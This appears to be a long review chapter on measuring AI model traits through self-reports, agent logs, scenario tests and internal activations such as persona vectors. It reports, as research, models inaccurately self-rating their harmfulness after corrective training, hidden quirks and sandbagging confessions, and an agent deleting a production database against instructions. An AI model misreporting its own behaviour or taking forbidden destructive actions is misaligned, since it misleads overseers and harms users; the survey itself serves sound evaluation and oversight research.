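How a model arrives at a description of itself affects how useful that description is. A model that repeats a description it learned in training may keep giving it after later training has made the model careless. A description the model inferred may be correct, but a developer could get the same one from any other capable model.

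Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, define introspection as a form of privileged access. Under their definition, a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation. A patient who learns from a thermometer that they have a fever hasn't introspected, because anyone else could read the thermometer.

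Song, Lederman and colleagues applied this definition to sampling temperature. Comşa and Shanahan had earlier asked a model to write a sentence and then judge whether its temperature was high or low, and they counted a correct answer as a minimal form of introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues repeated the test with four GPT and Gemini models. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one. They also judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same sentence, so they seem to have inferred it from the text. The test is a hard one, though, because temperature acts only after the network has computed its probabilities, and the network may contain no trace of the setting apart from the words already chosen.

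### Training in a behaviour without describing it

To rule out the possibility that a model is repeating what it has read about itself, researchers can give it a tendency that no document attributes to it. Jan Betley and colleagues did this in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as taking gambles, without describing it, and then asked about the behaviour in a session that contained no examples. The models could often describe what they had learned. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), one trained to write insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure".

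Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on open models. They asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and counted the answers that matched the training. All the answers matched after training on gambles, and 82 per cent did after training on insecure code. About 70 per cent matched after training on a game in which the model had to lure the user into saying a secret word.

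Bozoukov and colleagues don't report how untrained models answered, but another of their experiments gives a rough baseline. When they transferred the internal change from one kind of training to questions about the other, only 10 to 22 per cent of the answers matched. The wording of the questions therefore can't explain most of the effect.

A model could give these reports without examining itself. Training on gambles may strengthen everything connected with risk, including risky choices and the word "risk" in the model's answers about itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, suggest something similar for code: the original training text may already have linked insecure code with people's admissions of writing it. The self-description would then be true and have the same cause as the behaviour, without the model having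 consulted its behaviour.

### Preferences that nobody could guess

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made such associations much less useful by training in random preferences. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between two options of one kind. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats that differed in ceiling height, floor area and three other attributes. Each attribute received a random weight *w* between −100 and 100, and the character chose the option with the higher total

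w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅,

where each *x* is the option's normalised value on that attribute. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character, never showing them the weights. Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so common sense was no help.

The researchers then estimated the weights behind each model's new choices and separately asked the model how heavily it weighted each attribute. The reported and estimated weights correlated at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. Reports from the untrained versions correlated with the same weights at only .10 and −.01. When the researchers trained the models to report the weights for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to .74 and .75. The best result for people in comparable research is about .80.

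This is good evidence against repetition. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their own choices, because they never chose and reported in the same session. But Plunkett and colleagues didn't test whether an outsider could do as well after studying the same 50 choices. They also didn't establish whether the models introspected or the training simply produced matching reports as a side effect. The preferences belonged to characters the models were told to imagine being, so reporting them is quite different from a model describing itself as an assistant.

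### Reports of harmful behaviour

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested a tendency that matters more for safety. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it harmful in general, which is called emergent misalignment. They induced it by training three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then tried to reverse it by training on correct examples. At each stage, they scored the models' worst replies to provocative prompts and asked the models to rate themselves, for instance as harmless or harmful.

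Across 15 versions, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of .79. The self-ratings were less accurate about recovery. In the trivia models, corrective training lowered average measured harmfulness only from 0.71 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered self-rated harmfulness from 0.62 to 0.14. The smaller models in particular described their harmful behaviour as mostly gone when it wasn't. A developer who relied on the self-ratings would have stopped the corrective training too early.

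The wording of the question also seems to affect whether a model reports its tendencies. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a model to have known quirks, such as introducing errors when asked to fix spelling, and then asked them open questions about any unusual behaviour. The copies named their quirk less than 10 per cent of the time, and larger models did no better. Bozoukov and colleagues got far higher rates with questions that named the relevant choice, such as secure or insecure code. The two studies also tested different behaviours and models, but a developer who doesn't know what to ask about should probably expect the lower rate.

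Shenoy and colleagues raised the rate with an adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained to make many such copies describe their quirks. A model with 14 billion parameters then correctly described 77.3 per cent of quirks that were not in the adapter's training data, and one with 0.6 billion described 37.7 per cent. The adapter also produced false confessions of deliberate underperformance in 15.8 per cent of responses from models that had other hidden faults but not that one.

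### Does a model predict itself better than another model can?

None of these experiments directly compares the model with an outsider. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, made that comparison with questions about hypothetical answers. For example, they asked a model to suppose that it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount ___", and to give the second letter of its completion. If the model would have written "Fuji", the correct prediction was "u". The test worked as follows:

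1. Record how Llama 3.1 70B answers thousands of prompts.
2. Train Llama to predict features of its own answers.
3. Train GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's answers.
4. Compare their predictions of Llama's answers on new kinds of prompt.

Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent when predicting itself, and Llama scored 36.6 per cent when predicting GPT-4o. More training examples didn't close the gap. When Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude, its predictions also changed, matching the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

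The advantage was limited to short answers and required special training. Before that training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even afterwards, they couldn't predict the length of a reply or the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy. Llama was 74.5 per cent accurate at predicting whether it would abandon an answer when asked "Are you sure?", and GPT-4o was 76.5 per cent accurate at predicting this about Llama.

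Binder and colleagues suggest that the model computes its answer internally and then extracts the second letter. That would be a form of privileged access to one forthcoming answer rather than to a tendency.

Song, Mahowald and Hu raise the further objection that a model may predict itself best because it resembles itself more than any other model does, and a near-identical model would predict it well for the same reason. They tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in their random starting values. They asked each model which of two sentences was better, then compared its answers with the probabilities that it and the other models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than would be expected from similarity alone. These models had no training in self-prediction, and the test concerned grammar and word choice, so the result qualifies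 Binder's finding but does not overturn it.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used more natural cases. Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The researchers trained models to predict whether edits like this renaming would change their own replies. The predictions improved, even for prompts from a different source, but Karvonen and colleagues don't take this as a sign of introspection or privileged access. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed.

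### Predictions about AI assistants in general

Tendencies are closer to what a questionnaire is supposed to measure, and the evidence that models have privileged access to their own is the weakest. Blandfort and Pawar found that 12 models predicted their own behaviour poorly across nine evaluations. They also checked whether the little the models got right reflected knowledge specific to themselves.

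| Who made the prediction, after seeing the exact test questions | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself | .24 |
| The model, about "capable AI agents in general" | .28 |
| Other models, about themselves | .35 |

A model's predictions about itself also fitted other models' behaviour (.25) almost as well as its own (.27). Giving a model its own past results raised the correlation from .04 to .19, but Claude Sonnet 4 reached .28 as an outside analyst reading the same results.

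The models behaved differently from one another, so each had tendencies of its own to predict. On tasks that required an agent to follow a company's policy, up to 97 per cent of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model. After the researchers accounted for other models' behaviour, self-predictions still added a little information (a partial correlation of .12), which could reflect either slight self-knowledge or a careful reading of the questions. Leading models predicted their own behaviour no better than small ones, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage.

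### Self-ratings and developers' documents

If models mostly describe a generic assistant, their self-ratings should resemble the descriptions that developers publish. Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, had 22 models rate themselves from 0 to 100 on 464 pairs of opposite traits, such as kind and cruel, with a separate prompt for each pair. Two people then read the developers' principles, model specifications and similar documents, and matched the descriptions in them to the same trait pairs. The most frequent traits were knowledgeable (26 mentions), competent (25) and obedient (25).

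The researchers compared models' self-ratings with these documents, and nearly all the models described themselves as knowledgeable and competent. Some individual ratings also matched the documents, but others did not. OpenAI's documents describe an assistant that follows instructions, and GPT-5.2 rated itself more a follower than a leader. DeepSeek's documents stress compliance, but DeepSeek V3 rated itself as more rebellious than most models rated themselves. Claude rated itself as kind, as Anthropic's documents would suggest, but so did Qwen and Llama models, whose documents emphasise other qualities more.

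Prama and colleagues contrast the models' self-ratings with well-known failures. Lawyers have submitted court cases that ChatGPT invented, and in April 2026 a company's founder reported that a coding agent running on Claude had deleted its production database in nine seconds, despite instructions not to run destructive commands. Such incidents show that a flattering self-rating doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but they don't provide failure rates for the 22 models, so they can't show which self-ratings were wrong or by how much.

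The match with the documents is also weaker evidence of repetition than it seems. A company that publishes a description of a kind assistant usually also trains its model to be kind, so the model would rate itself as kind whether it was describing its behaviour accurately or repeating the description. Distinguishing the two would require a model whose behaviour differs from its published description, and the study did not measure behaviour, so it cannot identify such a model.

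The study does show that a profile can be coherent without being informative. Prama and colleagues predicted each rating from a model's other 463 ratings, based on how traits go together in the public's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. For 12 mostly proprietary models, the predicted and actual ratings correlated at .76 to .87. A model could produce such a high correlation by reproducing a familiar type of character, and GPT-5's closest match was Data, the scrupulous android in *Star Trek*. For the ten other models, the correlation was below .50 and sometimes about zero. Llama 4 rated itself as kind and respectful but also as traitorous, which suggests trouble with the rating task more than an unusual personality.

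### Why a narrow report can be accurate when a questionnaire is not

Blandfort and Pawar offer an explanation that fits both their results and Binder's. A model can compute the second letter of its answer while it responds to the question. But the rate at which it gives in to mistaken users depends on how it would respond in thousands of different conversations, and no single computation contains that rate. A model could report the rate only if training had also taught it the right description.

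Training on a narrow behaviour can do this by accident. Every example in the gambling experiment pushed the model the same way on risk, and the question "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" asks about exactly that. An item such as "I worry about things" has neither advantage. The model may be cautious with medical questions and careless with files, and training may never have given it one level of worry across all its work. It can also take a ready-made answer from what its training text says about assistants.

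Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour to teach them to describe their broad tendencies correctly. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so they partly described what they had been like before. Their self-descriptions improved, but the improvement didn't carry over to other kinds of behaviour.

Self-reports are most useful for detecting a specific change in behaviour. Before and after a round of training, a developer can ask a model whether it writes secure code, and inspect the code if the answer changes. The developer should inspect the code even if the answer stays the same, because models often fail to report what they have learned.

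## Can traits be measured from what models do, without asking them?

An AI agent leaves a log of every step it takes, so researchers can look for traits in the log instead of in the model's answers. They might count how often each model checks its work and see whether the models that check most when writing code also check most when booking flights. The fullest attempt so far is A-B-D (Agent Behavioral-Data), which Zhao and colleagues published in September 2026.

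### Turning logs into features

Zhao and colleagues collected 345,667 recorded runs from 21 public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The tasks fell into 12 types, including software engineering, web browsing, office work and customer service.

The logs also came from many harnesses. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains that a language model on its own answers one prompt and stops. A harness, or scaffold, is the software that turns the model into an agent by giving it a task and a list of tools, carrying out the commands it writes, and sending back the results.

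The researchers discarded unusable runs, such as those with fewer than five steps, and then kept only models that had attempted at least two types of task. They then took at most 30 runs from each combination of model, task and harness. This left 27,803 runs from 80 models and 50 harnesses.

Next, they turned each run into 318 numbers, called features, 211 of which describe actions. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read every step, picked out up to three short quotes that showed what the agent was doing, and labelled each quote with one of ten actions, such as planning, reasoning or executing. The labels come from a taxonomy that *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) built from descriptions of agents in research papers. These 211 features record how often each action occurs, which actions occur together, which follows which, and whether they come early or late in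 the run.

The other 107 features describe language. After removing code, file paths and similar material, the researchers used LIWC-22, a dictionary-based program, to calculate measures such as the percentage of an agent's words that are negations or polite expressions.

### Removing the effects of task and harness

Debugging requires more reading than customer service does, and some harnesses tell the model to write a plan first. To separate these influences from the model's own tendencies, Zhao and colleagues fitted this formula to each feature:

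y = μ + α + β + γ + e.

- y is the feature's value in one run, such as the share of labels that are planning.
- μ is a baseline.
- α is the effect of the type of task.
- β is the effect of the harness.
- γ is the model's own tendency.
- e is the remaining variation between runs.

They then subtracted the task and harness effects. For example, if 30 per cent of the labels in a run are planning, and the type of task adds 6 points and the harness adds 9 compared with the average, the adjusted value is 15 per cent.

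The formula assumes that a harness affects every model equally. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) shows that this isn't quite true of coding ability. One harness gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53 per cent, but gave GPT-4o one of its worst, 26 per cent. Still, particular pairings of model and harness accounted for only 5 to 9 per cent of the variance in ability, so the assumption may be a fair approximation for behaviour too.

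A bigger omission from the A-B-D formula is reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) compared runs of Claude Opus 4.8 in one harness at different effort settings. The model reviewed its changes after the last edit in 12.7 per cent of runs at low effort and in 66.8 per cent at the highest setting tested. A researcher could easily mistake that difference for a difference in conscientiousness.

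### Three filters

Zhao and colleagues kept a feature only if it passed three tests.

| Test | What it requires | Threshold | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | A model's average on a task is similar in two random halves of its runs | .70 | 179 of 318 |
| Consistency | Models that score high on one type of task tend to score high on others | .30 | 118 |
| Discriminability | Enough of the variation lies between models | .10 | 79 |

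For stability, they correlated the two halves and used the Spearman-Brown formula to correct for the halves' smaller size, so an uncorrected correlation of about .54 was enough. For consistency, they correlated the models' averages on each pair of task types, then averaged those correlations. Discriminability is the share of a feature's variance that comes from differences between models rather than between runs of the same model.

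The .70 is a conventional minimum for reliability. The researchers chose .30 because correlations in human personality research rarely exceed it, and .10 because it separated the better features from a large group near zero.

### Six factors and the Big Five

Of the 79 remaining features, 31 describe actions and 48 describe language. Factor analysis reduced the action features to two factors and the language features to four.

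| Factor | What a high-scoring model does | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States its next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just seen before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o | GPT-5 Codex |
| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you" and "please" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen3.6 27B |
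| Energetic | Narrates its work, as in "let me check" | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Absolutist | Uses words such as "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |

The factors were almost unrelated to how the models described themselves. Across all pairs of a factor and a self-reported Big Five trait, the correlation averaged .11 in absolute value, and chance alone would produce an average of about .09 with 80 models. The energetic factor correlated with extraversion at .07. The strongest correlation between a factor and the trait it was supposed to match was −.20, between responsible and agreeableness.

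Zhao and colleagues contrast this with correlations of about .30 in people, although other estimates are closer to .20. With 80 models, a true correlation of .20 would be statistically significant less than half the time, so the result can't show that models know themselves less well than people do. The behaviours are also only loosely matched to the traits. Phrases such as "let me check" are a poor measure of extraversion, and a model could describe itself accurately on the questionnaire without using them.

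### How stable are these traits?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models have traits that are stable across tasks and harnesses. Their filters removed unstable features, so the stability of the 79 that passed is not in itself evidence for this. The number that passed is better evidence, because a feature that varied at random would almost certainly have failed. But many of the features overlap, as planning after evaluation and planning after reflection do, so they are not 79 separate findings.

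The researchers also repeated the analysis 12 times, leaving out one type of task each time. The two action factors barely changed. Absolutist was the least stable. Without the software engineering runs, its closest match had a similarity of only .61, and .85 is the usual minimum for calling two factors similar. But each repeat used the same filters and most of the same data. Calculating a model's profile from some tasks and using it to predict the model's behaviour in others would be a harder test.

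Badertdinov and Golubev came closer to such a test with 143,209 coding runs. They described each combination of model, harness and settings by eight features, such as how often it ran tests, and calculated its profile separately on two halves of the software projects. Using a profile from one half, they could identify the same combination in the other half 85.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.9 per cent for guessing among the 111 candidates. When they compared only the 107 combinations that used the same harness, the figure was 85.5 per cent.

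Some of that success may be because the combinations attempted different tasks. But in a smaller comparison where 16 combinations attempted the same tasks in five programming languages, profiles from some languages identified the right combination in the others 90.3 per cent of the time. Models seem to have lasting habits, at least in coding, but the habits that identify a model may reveal nothing about how careful it is.

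A-B-D's thresholds also allow much inconsistency. A feature could pass even if 90 per cent of its variance came from differences between runs of the same model. If a feature's consistency across tasks is .30, the formula used earlier for Newcomb's summer camp implies that its average over 12 types of task would correlate only about .50 with behaviour on one more type. Some features did much better than the minimum, such as models' use of "we", which had a consistency of .71.

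The published scores appear to include an accidental retest, because Claude Opus 4.5 is listed under two names. On five factors, its two scores differ by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations, while two models picked at random would differ by about 1.1 on average. On the absolutist factor, however, one score is 2.38 standard deviations above average and the other is 0.66 below.

### What the labels and logs leave out

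The action factors depend on GPT-OSS-120B's labels, which Zhao and colleagues checked against one person's labels for only 56 steps. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was .30 overall, .22 for planning and .14 for reasoning. Those two actions matter most for "planful" and "deliberate". GPT-OSS-120B labelled 22 of the steps as planning, while the person labelled 11.

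People can apply the categories more consistently than this. When two of the researchers who worked with Gao and colleagues labelled 20 sentences from research papers, they agreed on the ten actions with a kappa of .87, although such sentences are much tidier than agent logs. Consistent labelling errors would not cancel out over A-B-D's 947,383 steps, as random ones largely would. For example, if the annotator treats every "let me" as a plan, models that narrate their work will appear to plan more than they do.

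A plan also counts only if it appears in the log. Nearly every OpenAI model scored below average on planful, perhaps partly because OpenAI doesn't release its reasoning models' full written reasoning. But GPT-4.1, which has no hidden reasoning, also scored low, so that can't be the whole explanation.

The logs can be wrong. About a sixth of the sampled runs came from HAL, a leaderboard set up to test agents under common conditions (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*). *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined 2,334 HAL records from an airline customer-service test. In 68 per cent, the list of the agent's actions also included actions by the grading software, which had replayed the correct solution in the same environment. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, yet the list contained the complete solution. HAL's maintainers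 confirmed the error. Whether it affected A-B-D depends on which part of the logs the researchers used.

All of the runs come from benchmarks, although the researchers describe them as coming from the wild. Just over half of the sample is from Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents work by typing commands. Few runs involve a conversation with a user, and none shows an agent working for the same company for months. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Badertdinov and Golubev acknowledge about their own coding runs.

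### A factor's name is a separate claim

The "responsible" factor measures whether a model writes as if it were working alongside the reader. An agent could write "we" and "please" often and still delete a customer's database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is among the lowest scorers, and a buyer who saw only the factor's name might wrongly conclude that the model is reckless. The factor also correlated at −.31 with task success and at −.68 with release date, so it may mostly capture an older, chattier style of writing.

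To justify the name, researchers would need evidence that high scorers act responsibly, for instance that they ask before doing something irreversible or report their own mistakes. Until then, "collaborative wording" would be a safer label. The name "Planful" is more suitable, and planful models succeeded more often (.38). But newer models are also more planful (.42), so the planful models' success may come from other improvements in newer models.

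### Situational judgement tests

Logs show only the situations that agents happened to meet. To study a particular kind of decision, researchers can write the situations themselves. The advice study by Taubenfeld and colleagues at Google, mentioned earlier, did this with situational judgement tests, which psychologists use to assess how people would handle a dilemma. The researchers started with 260 questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and proceeded as follows:

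1. Turn each statement into advice. A statement about putting oneself in another person's shoes when upset became a recommendation that upset people should do so. Statements such as "I sweat when anxious" don't translate into advice, so the researchers dropped them, which left 155.
2. Have a language model write 16 dilemmas per statement, each with one action that fits the statement and one that contradicts it.
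3. Have three people check each dilemma, and keep it only if all three approve. This left 2,262.
4. Ask ten other people which action is better.
5. Ask each of the 25 models for advice on each dilemma 20 times, and have an LLM judge classify the replies.

To test the checkers, the researchers paired statements with the wrong dilemmas in 100 cases. The checkers' rejection rate rose from 8 to 87 per cent, which indicates that they were paying attention.

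The first gap is that models sometimes disagree with a clear human majority. In one dilemma, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't looked at their savings or work schedule. All the annotators recommended waiting, while Grok 4 recommended booking. When all ten annotators agreed, the largest models nearly always chose the same action as them. When 80 to 90 per cent agreed, even the best models recommended the other action in roughly 15 to 20 per cent of cases, and small models often did little better than chance. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models tended to encourage emotional openness at work where people preferred composure, and to avoid conflict where people would assert themselves.

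Some of these majorities may be less clear than they look. If 65 per cent of the public favoured an action, at least eight members of a ten-person panel would favour it about a quarter of the time. Nearly all the annotators were from the United States or Britain.

The other gap appeared where people were divided. Even when the annotators split evenly, a model gave the same recommendation in over 91 per cent of its replies on average. One person asked 20 times would probably be consistent too, so Taubenfeld and colleagues made a fairer comparison between ten people and ten models, taking one reply from each model. These replies still agreed at least 83 per cent of the time on average. They point out that users who switch to another assistant will probably get the same advice, though they don't argue that an assistant should copy the public's divisions.

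### Why a scenario answer is not an act

A situational judgement test doesn't ask the model to describe itself, but it still records only the model's advice, which the user would have to act on and bear the consequences of. A model that advises a user to check their savings before buying a ticket might still buy it without checking if it had the user's credit card. In HAL's flight-booking test, Kapoor and colleagues found agents paying with the wrong card, which asking for advice would not have revealed. Anthropic's guidance on testing agents similarly distinguishes an agent's report that it has booked a flight from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database.

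The prompt also told models to recommend exactly one action in no more than two sentences. Without that instruction, most models often responded that both options were possible. The results therefore describe what a model recommends when a user insists on a clear answer, which may differ from its initial response.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Cost | Coverage | Independence from self-description |
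|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | Lowest | Anything the items mention, including rare situations | None |
| Written scenarios | Moderate, because people have to check them | Dilemmas the researcher chooses | Partial: the model states a choice but doesn't describe itself |
| Samples of replies with human or LLM ratings | Moderate, or high with many human raters | Conversation on the chosen prompts | High, though an LLM judge may share the model's idea of a good reply |
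| Recorded behaviour | Low for existing logs, high for new runs | Whatever the agents happened to do | Highest for commands, lower for features based on the agent's own commentary |

Taubenfeld and colleagues spent about $1,000 on access to models, not counting some 23,000 human judgements and the models they ran on their own hardware. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or nearly $2 a run. The true figure may be lower, because Liu found that many of HAL's published costs counted the same model calls twice.

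Reusing logs avoids most of that expense, which made A-B-D possible. A developer with a new model has no logs to reuse, and would have to pay for new runs in each harness and at each effort setting that customers are likely to use. Rare behaviour is more expensive to measure because it takes more runs to observe. If an agent deletes the wrong file once in a thousand runs, there is about a 37 per cent chance that it won't do so in 1,000 runs, so a developer worried about deletions would do better to build tasks designed to elicit them.

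## Can traits be read from a model's internal activations?

Questionnaires and logs record what a model produces. Researchers with access to the network can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. If these numbers differ consistently between cautious and careless answers, the difference defines a direction, and researchers can measure where a new answer's activations fall along it.

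*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 Anthropic paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues, introduced the term "persona vectors" for such directions. It focuses on three unwelcome traits: sycophancy, hallucination (making up facts) and "evil" (the tendency to harm or manipulate people).

### Finding a trait direction

The procedure starts with a short description of the trait, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, later used it for the Big Five. The details vary between studies, but the main steps are these:

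1. Have a language model write pairs of system prompts, one calling for the trait and the other against it, and questions likely to bring it out. Feng and colleagues used five pairs and 40 questions, half of which they kept for testing.
2. Put the same questions to the model under both kinds of prompt.
3. Have an LLM judge score each answer for the trait, and discard answers that didn't follow their prompt.
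4. Record the activations at one layer, a stage of the network's computation, and average them over the tokens of each answer.
5. Average the activations within each group and subtract.

The trait direction is therefore

v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it).

Real layers have thousands of numbers, but suppose a layer had only two. Two cautious answers have activations (4, 7) and (6, 5), and two careless ones have (1, 2) and (3, 2). The group averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so the difference between them is v = (3, 4).

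### Monitoring and steering

To monitor a model, researchers project a new activation a onto the direction:

p = (a · v) / |v|.

Here |v|, the length of v, is 5. The average careless answer has a projection of (2 × 3 + 2 × 4) / 5 = 2.8, and the average cautious one has 7.8. A new answer with the activation (4, 3) has a projection of 4.8, which is 40 per cent of the way from the careless average to the cautious one.

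Software steers the model by adding a multiple of v to the activation while the model generates text. Adding half of v turns (4, 3) into (5.5, 5) and raises the projection to 7.3. Subtracting v pushes the model in the opposite direction.

Chen and colleagues used projections to predict the traits a reply would express before the model began writing it. Lambert reports that the projection at the last token of the prompt predicts how strongly the reply will express the trait, so a developer could flag a risky reply in advance. Steering a model slightly towards "evil" made its advice slightly less ethical, while steering it five times as strongly produced extreme and harmful content.

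Developers can also use the method to screen training data. They can calculate how far each training example's activations differ from the original model's along a trait direction, and remove examples likely to shift the model's character. According to Lambert, this catches some examples that ordinary content filters miss. Developers can also add the unwanted direction to the model's activations during training. If the activations are already pushed towards sycophancy, for example, fitting the data requires less change to the model in that direction.

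### The Assistant Axis

A persona vector describes one trait, but Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped whole characters to find where the ordinary chatbot sits among them. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. In each role, each model answered the same 240 questions under five system prompts, giving 1,200 answers per role. An LLM judge identified the answers in which the model had taken on the role.

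Lu and colleagues averaged the activations for each role and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from dramatic or fantastical characters, such as bards, to roles such as evaluator and analyst. The default assistant was close to the evaluator and analyst end. They then defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average over the roles.

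Other language models played users in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant's end in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away from it when users discussed emotional problems or asked whether the AI was conscious. The content of the latest user message predicted 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in a model's position. A model that had drifted could return when the user asked for practical explanations.

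Drift made harmful behaviour more likely. The researchers asked a model to play a role, measured its position on the axis during its first reply, and then made a harmful request. The correlation between position and the rate of harmful replies was .39 to .52 in absolute value, so position accounted for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation in that rate. The role itself also mattered, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful replies.

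To limit drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum for an activation's projection on the axis and adjusted the activation only when its projection fell below that minimum, raising it to the minimum. This reduced harmful replies to role-play prompts by nearly 60 per cent in Qwen and Llama without lowering their overall performance on four tests of ability. They chose the settings using the results of these same tests, so the effect on new prompts may be smaller.

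### A trait score without a questionnaire

In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) turned projections into Big Five scores. They prompted a model towards and away from a trait, and an LLM judge scored both sets of answers from 0 to 100. They then measured where the model's activations under a neutral prompt fell between the two extremes. In the example above, the new answer was 40 per cent of the way along. If the judge had scored the extremes 10 and 90, the trait score would be 10 + 0.4 × 80 = 42.

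The table shows the average scores for Qwen 2.5 7B over ten versions of each test, with the standard deviation between versions.

| Method | Neuroticism | Extraversion |
|---|---|---|
| 50-item questionnaire | 45.0 ± 18.1 | 47.5 ± 10.5 |
| 120-item questionnaire | 38.5 ± 9.0 | 66.7 ± 12.8 |
| Open questions with an LLM judge | 28.8 ± 2.9 | 58.8 ± 15.3 |
| Activations | 36.5 ± 0.8 | 42.9 ± 2.5 |

The activation scores varied least, which makes them more reliable but not necessarily valid. The methods give different results for how extraverted the model is, and the table doesn't show which is right. The activation score also depends on the two extremes. If a researcher wrote a more extreme prompt for introversion, the neutral answers could move up the scale even though the model hadn't changed.

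### Circularity between questions and activations

These methods read activations but still begin with question-and-answer probing. Researchers choose the questions, prompt the model to answer in a certain way, and usually have a judge decide what counts as the trait. If they then test the resulting activation direction with similar questions and a similar judge, the result may only reflect those earlier choices.

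Frising and Balcells (2025) link questionnaires to activations especially closely in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*. They had Llama 3.3 70B complete a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. They then gave the model the resulting character descriptions, recorded its activations while it answered unrelated questions, and used regression to find the activation directions that best predicted the questionnaire scores.

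To test the extraversion direction, the model had to choose the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten. Steering along this direction moved its choices from introverted to extraverted statements, but five of the ten statements came from the questionnaire that had produced the direction. Steering had little visible effect on open-ended answers. When the prompt described an extraverted character, steering no longer changed the choice of statements either.

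*PERSONA* reports a stronger result and uses questionnaires less directly. Feng and colleagues rewrote the items of the Big Five Inventory as scenarios, because models' self-reports often differ from their behaviour. GPT-4.1-mini rated the steered model's answers. For most traits, the scores rose almost linearly as steering increased, with correlations above .9. Steering towards "dependable" made little difference, probably because the model already scored near the maximum.

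The method can still be circular. Suppose that both the model and the judge treat politeness as compassion. A prompt for compassion would then produce polite answers, and the direction would point towards politeness. Steering would make the model more polite and the judge would rate it as more compassionate, so the direction would be wrongly labelled "compassion" even though every step had worked.

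Feng and colleagues partly addressed this by having three human experts rate 200 of the answers without knowing how the model had been steered. The judge's ratings correlated with the experts' at .91 on average, so the scores aren't peculiar to one judge. But the experts applied the same criteria to the same answers, and couldn't tell whether a model that sounded compassionate would act that way.

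The directions also overlap. Those for "calm" and "dependable" had a cosine similarity of .75, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in direction, although Feng and colleagues describe the directions as approximately orthogonal, or nearly independent. A high projection on either direction could therefore partly reflect the other trait, which is a problem for discriminant validity.

### Testing a direction against choices

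Researchers can avoid this circularity by testing a direction on an outcome that needs no judgement about how an answer sounds. Sun and Zhang (2026) did this with economic games in *Persona Vectors in Games*. They built an altruism direction for Qwen 2.5 7B from moral dilemmas, then had the model divide $100 with another player who had no say. It gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it. The amount given is much better evidence than a judge's rating, although the model was still making a choice in a game that was only described to it.

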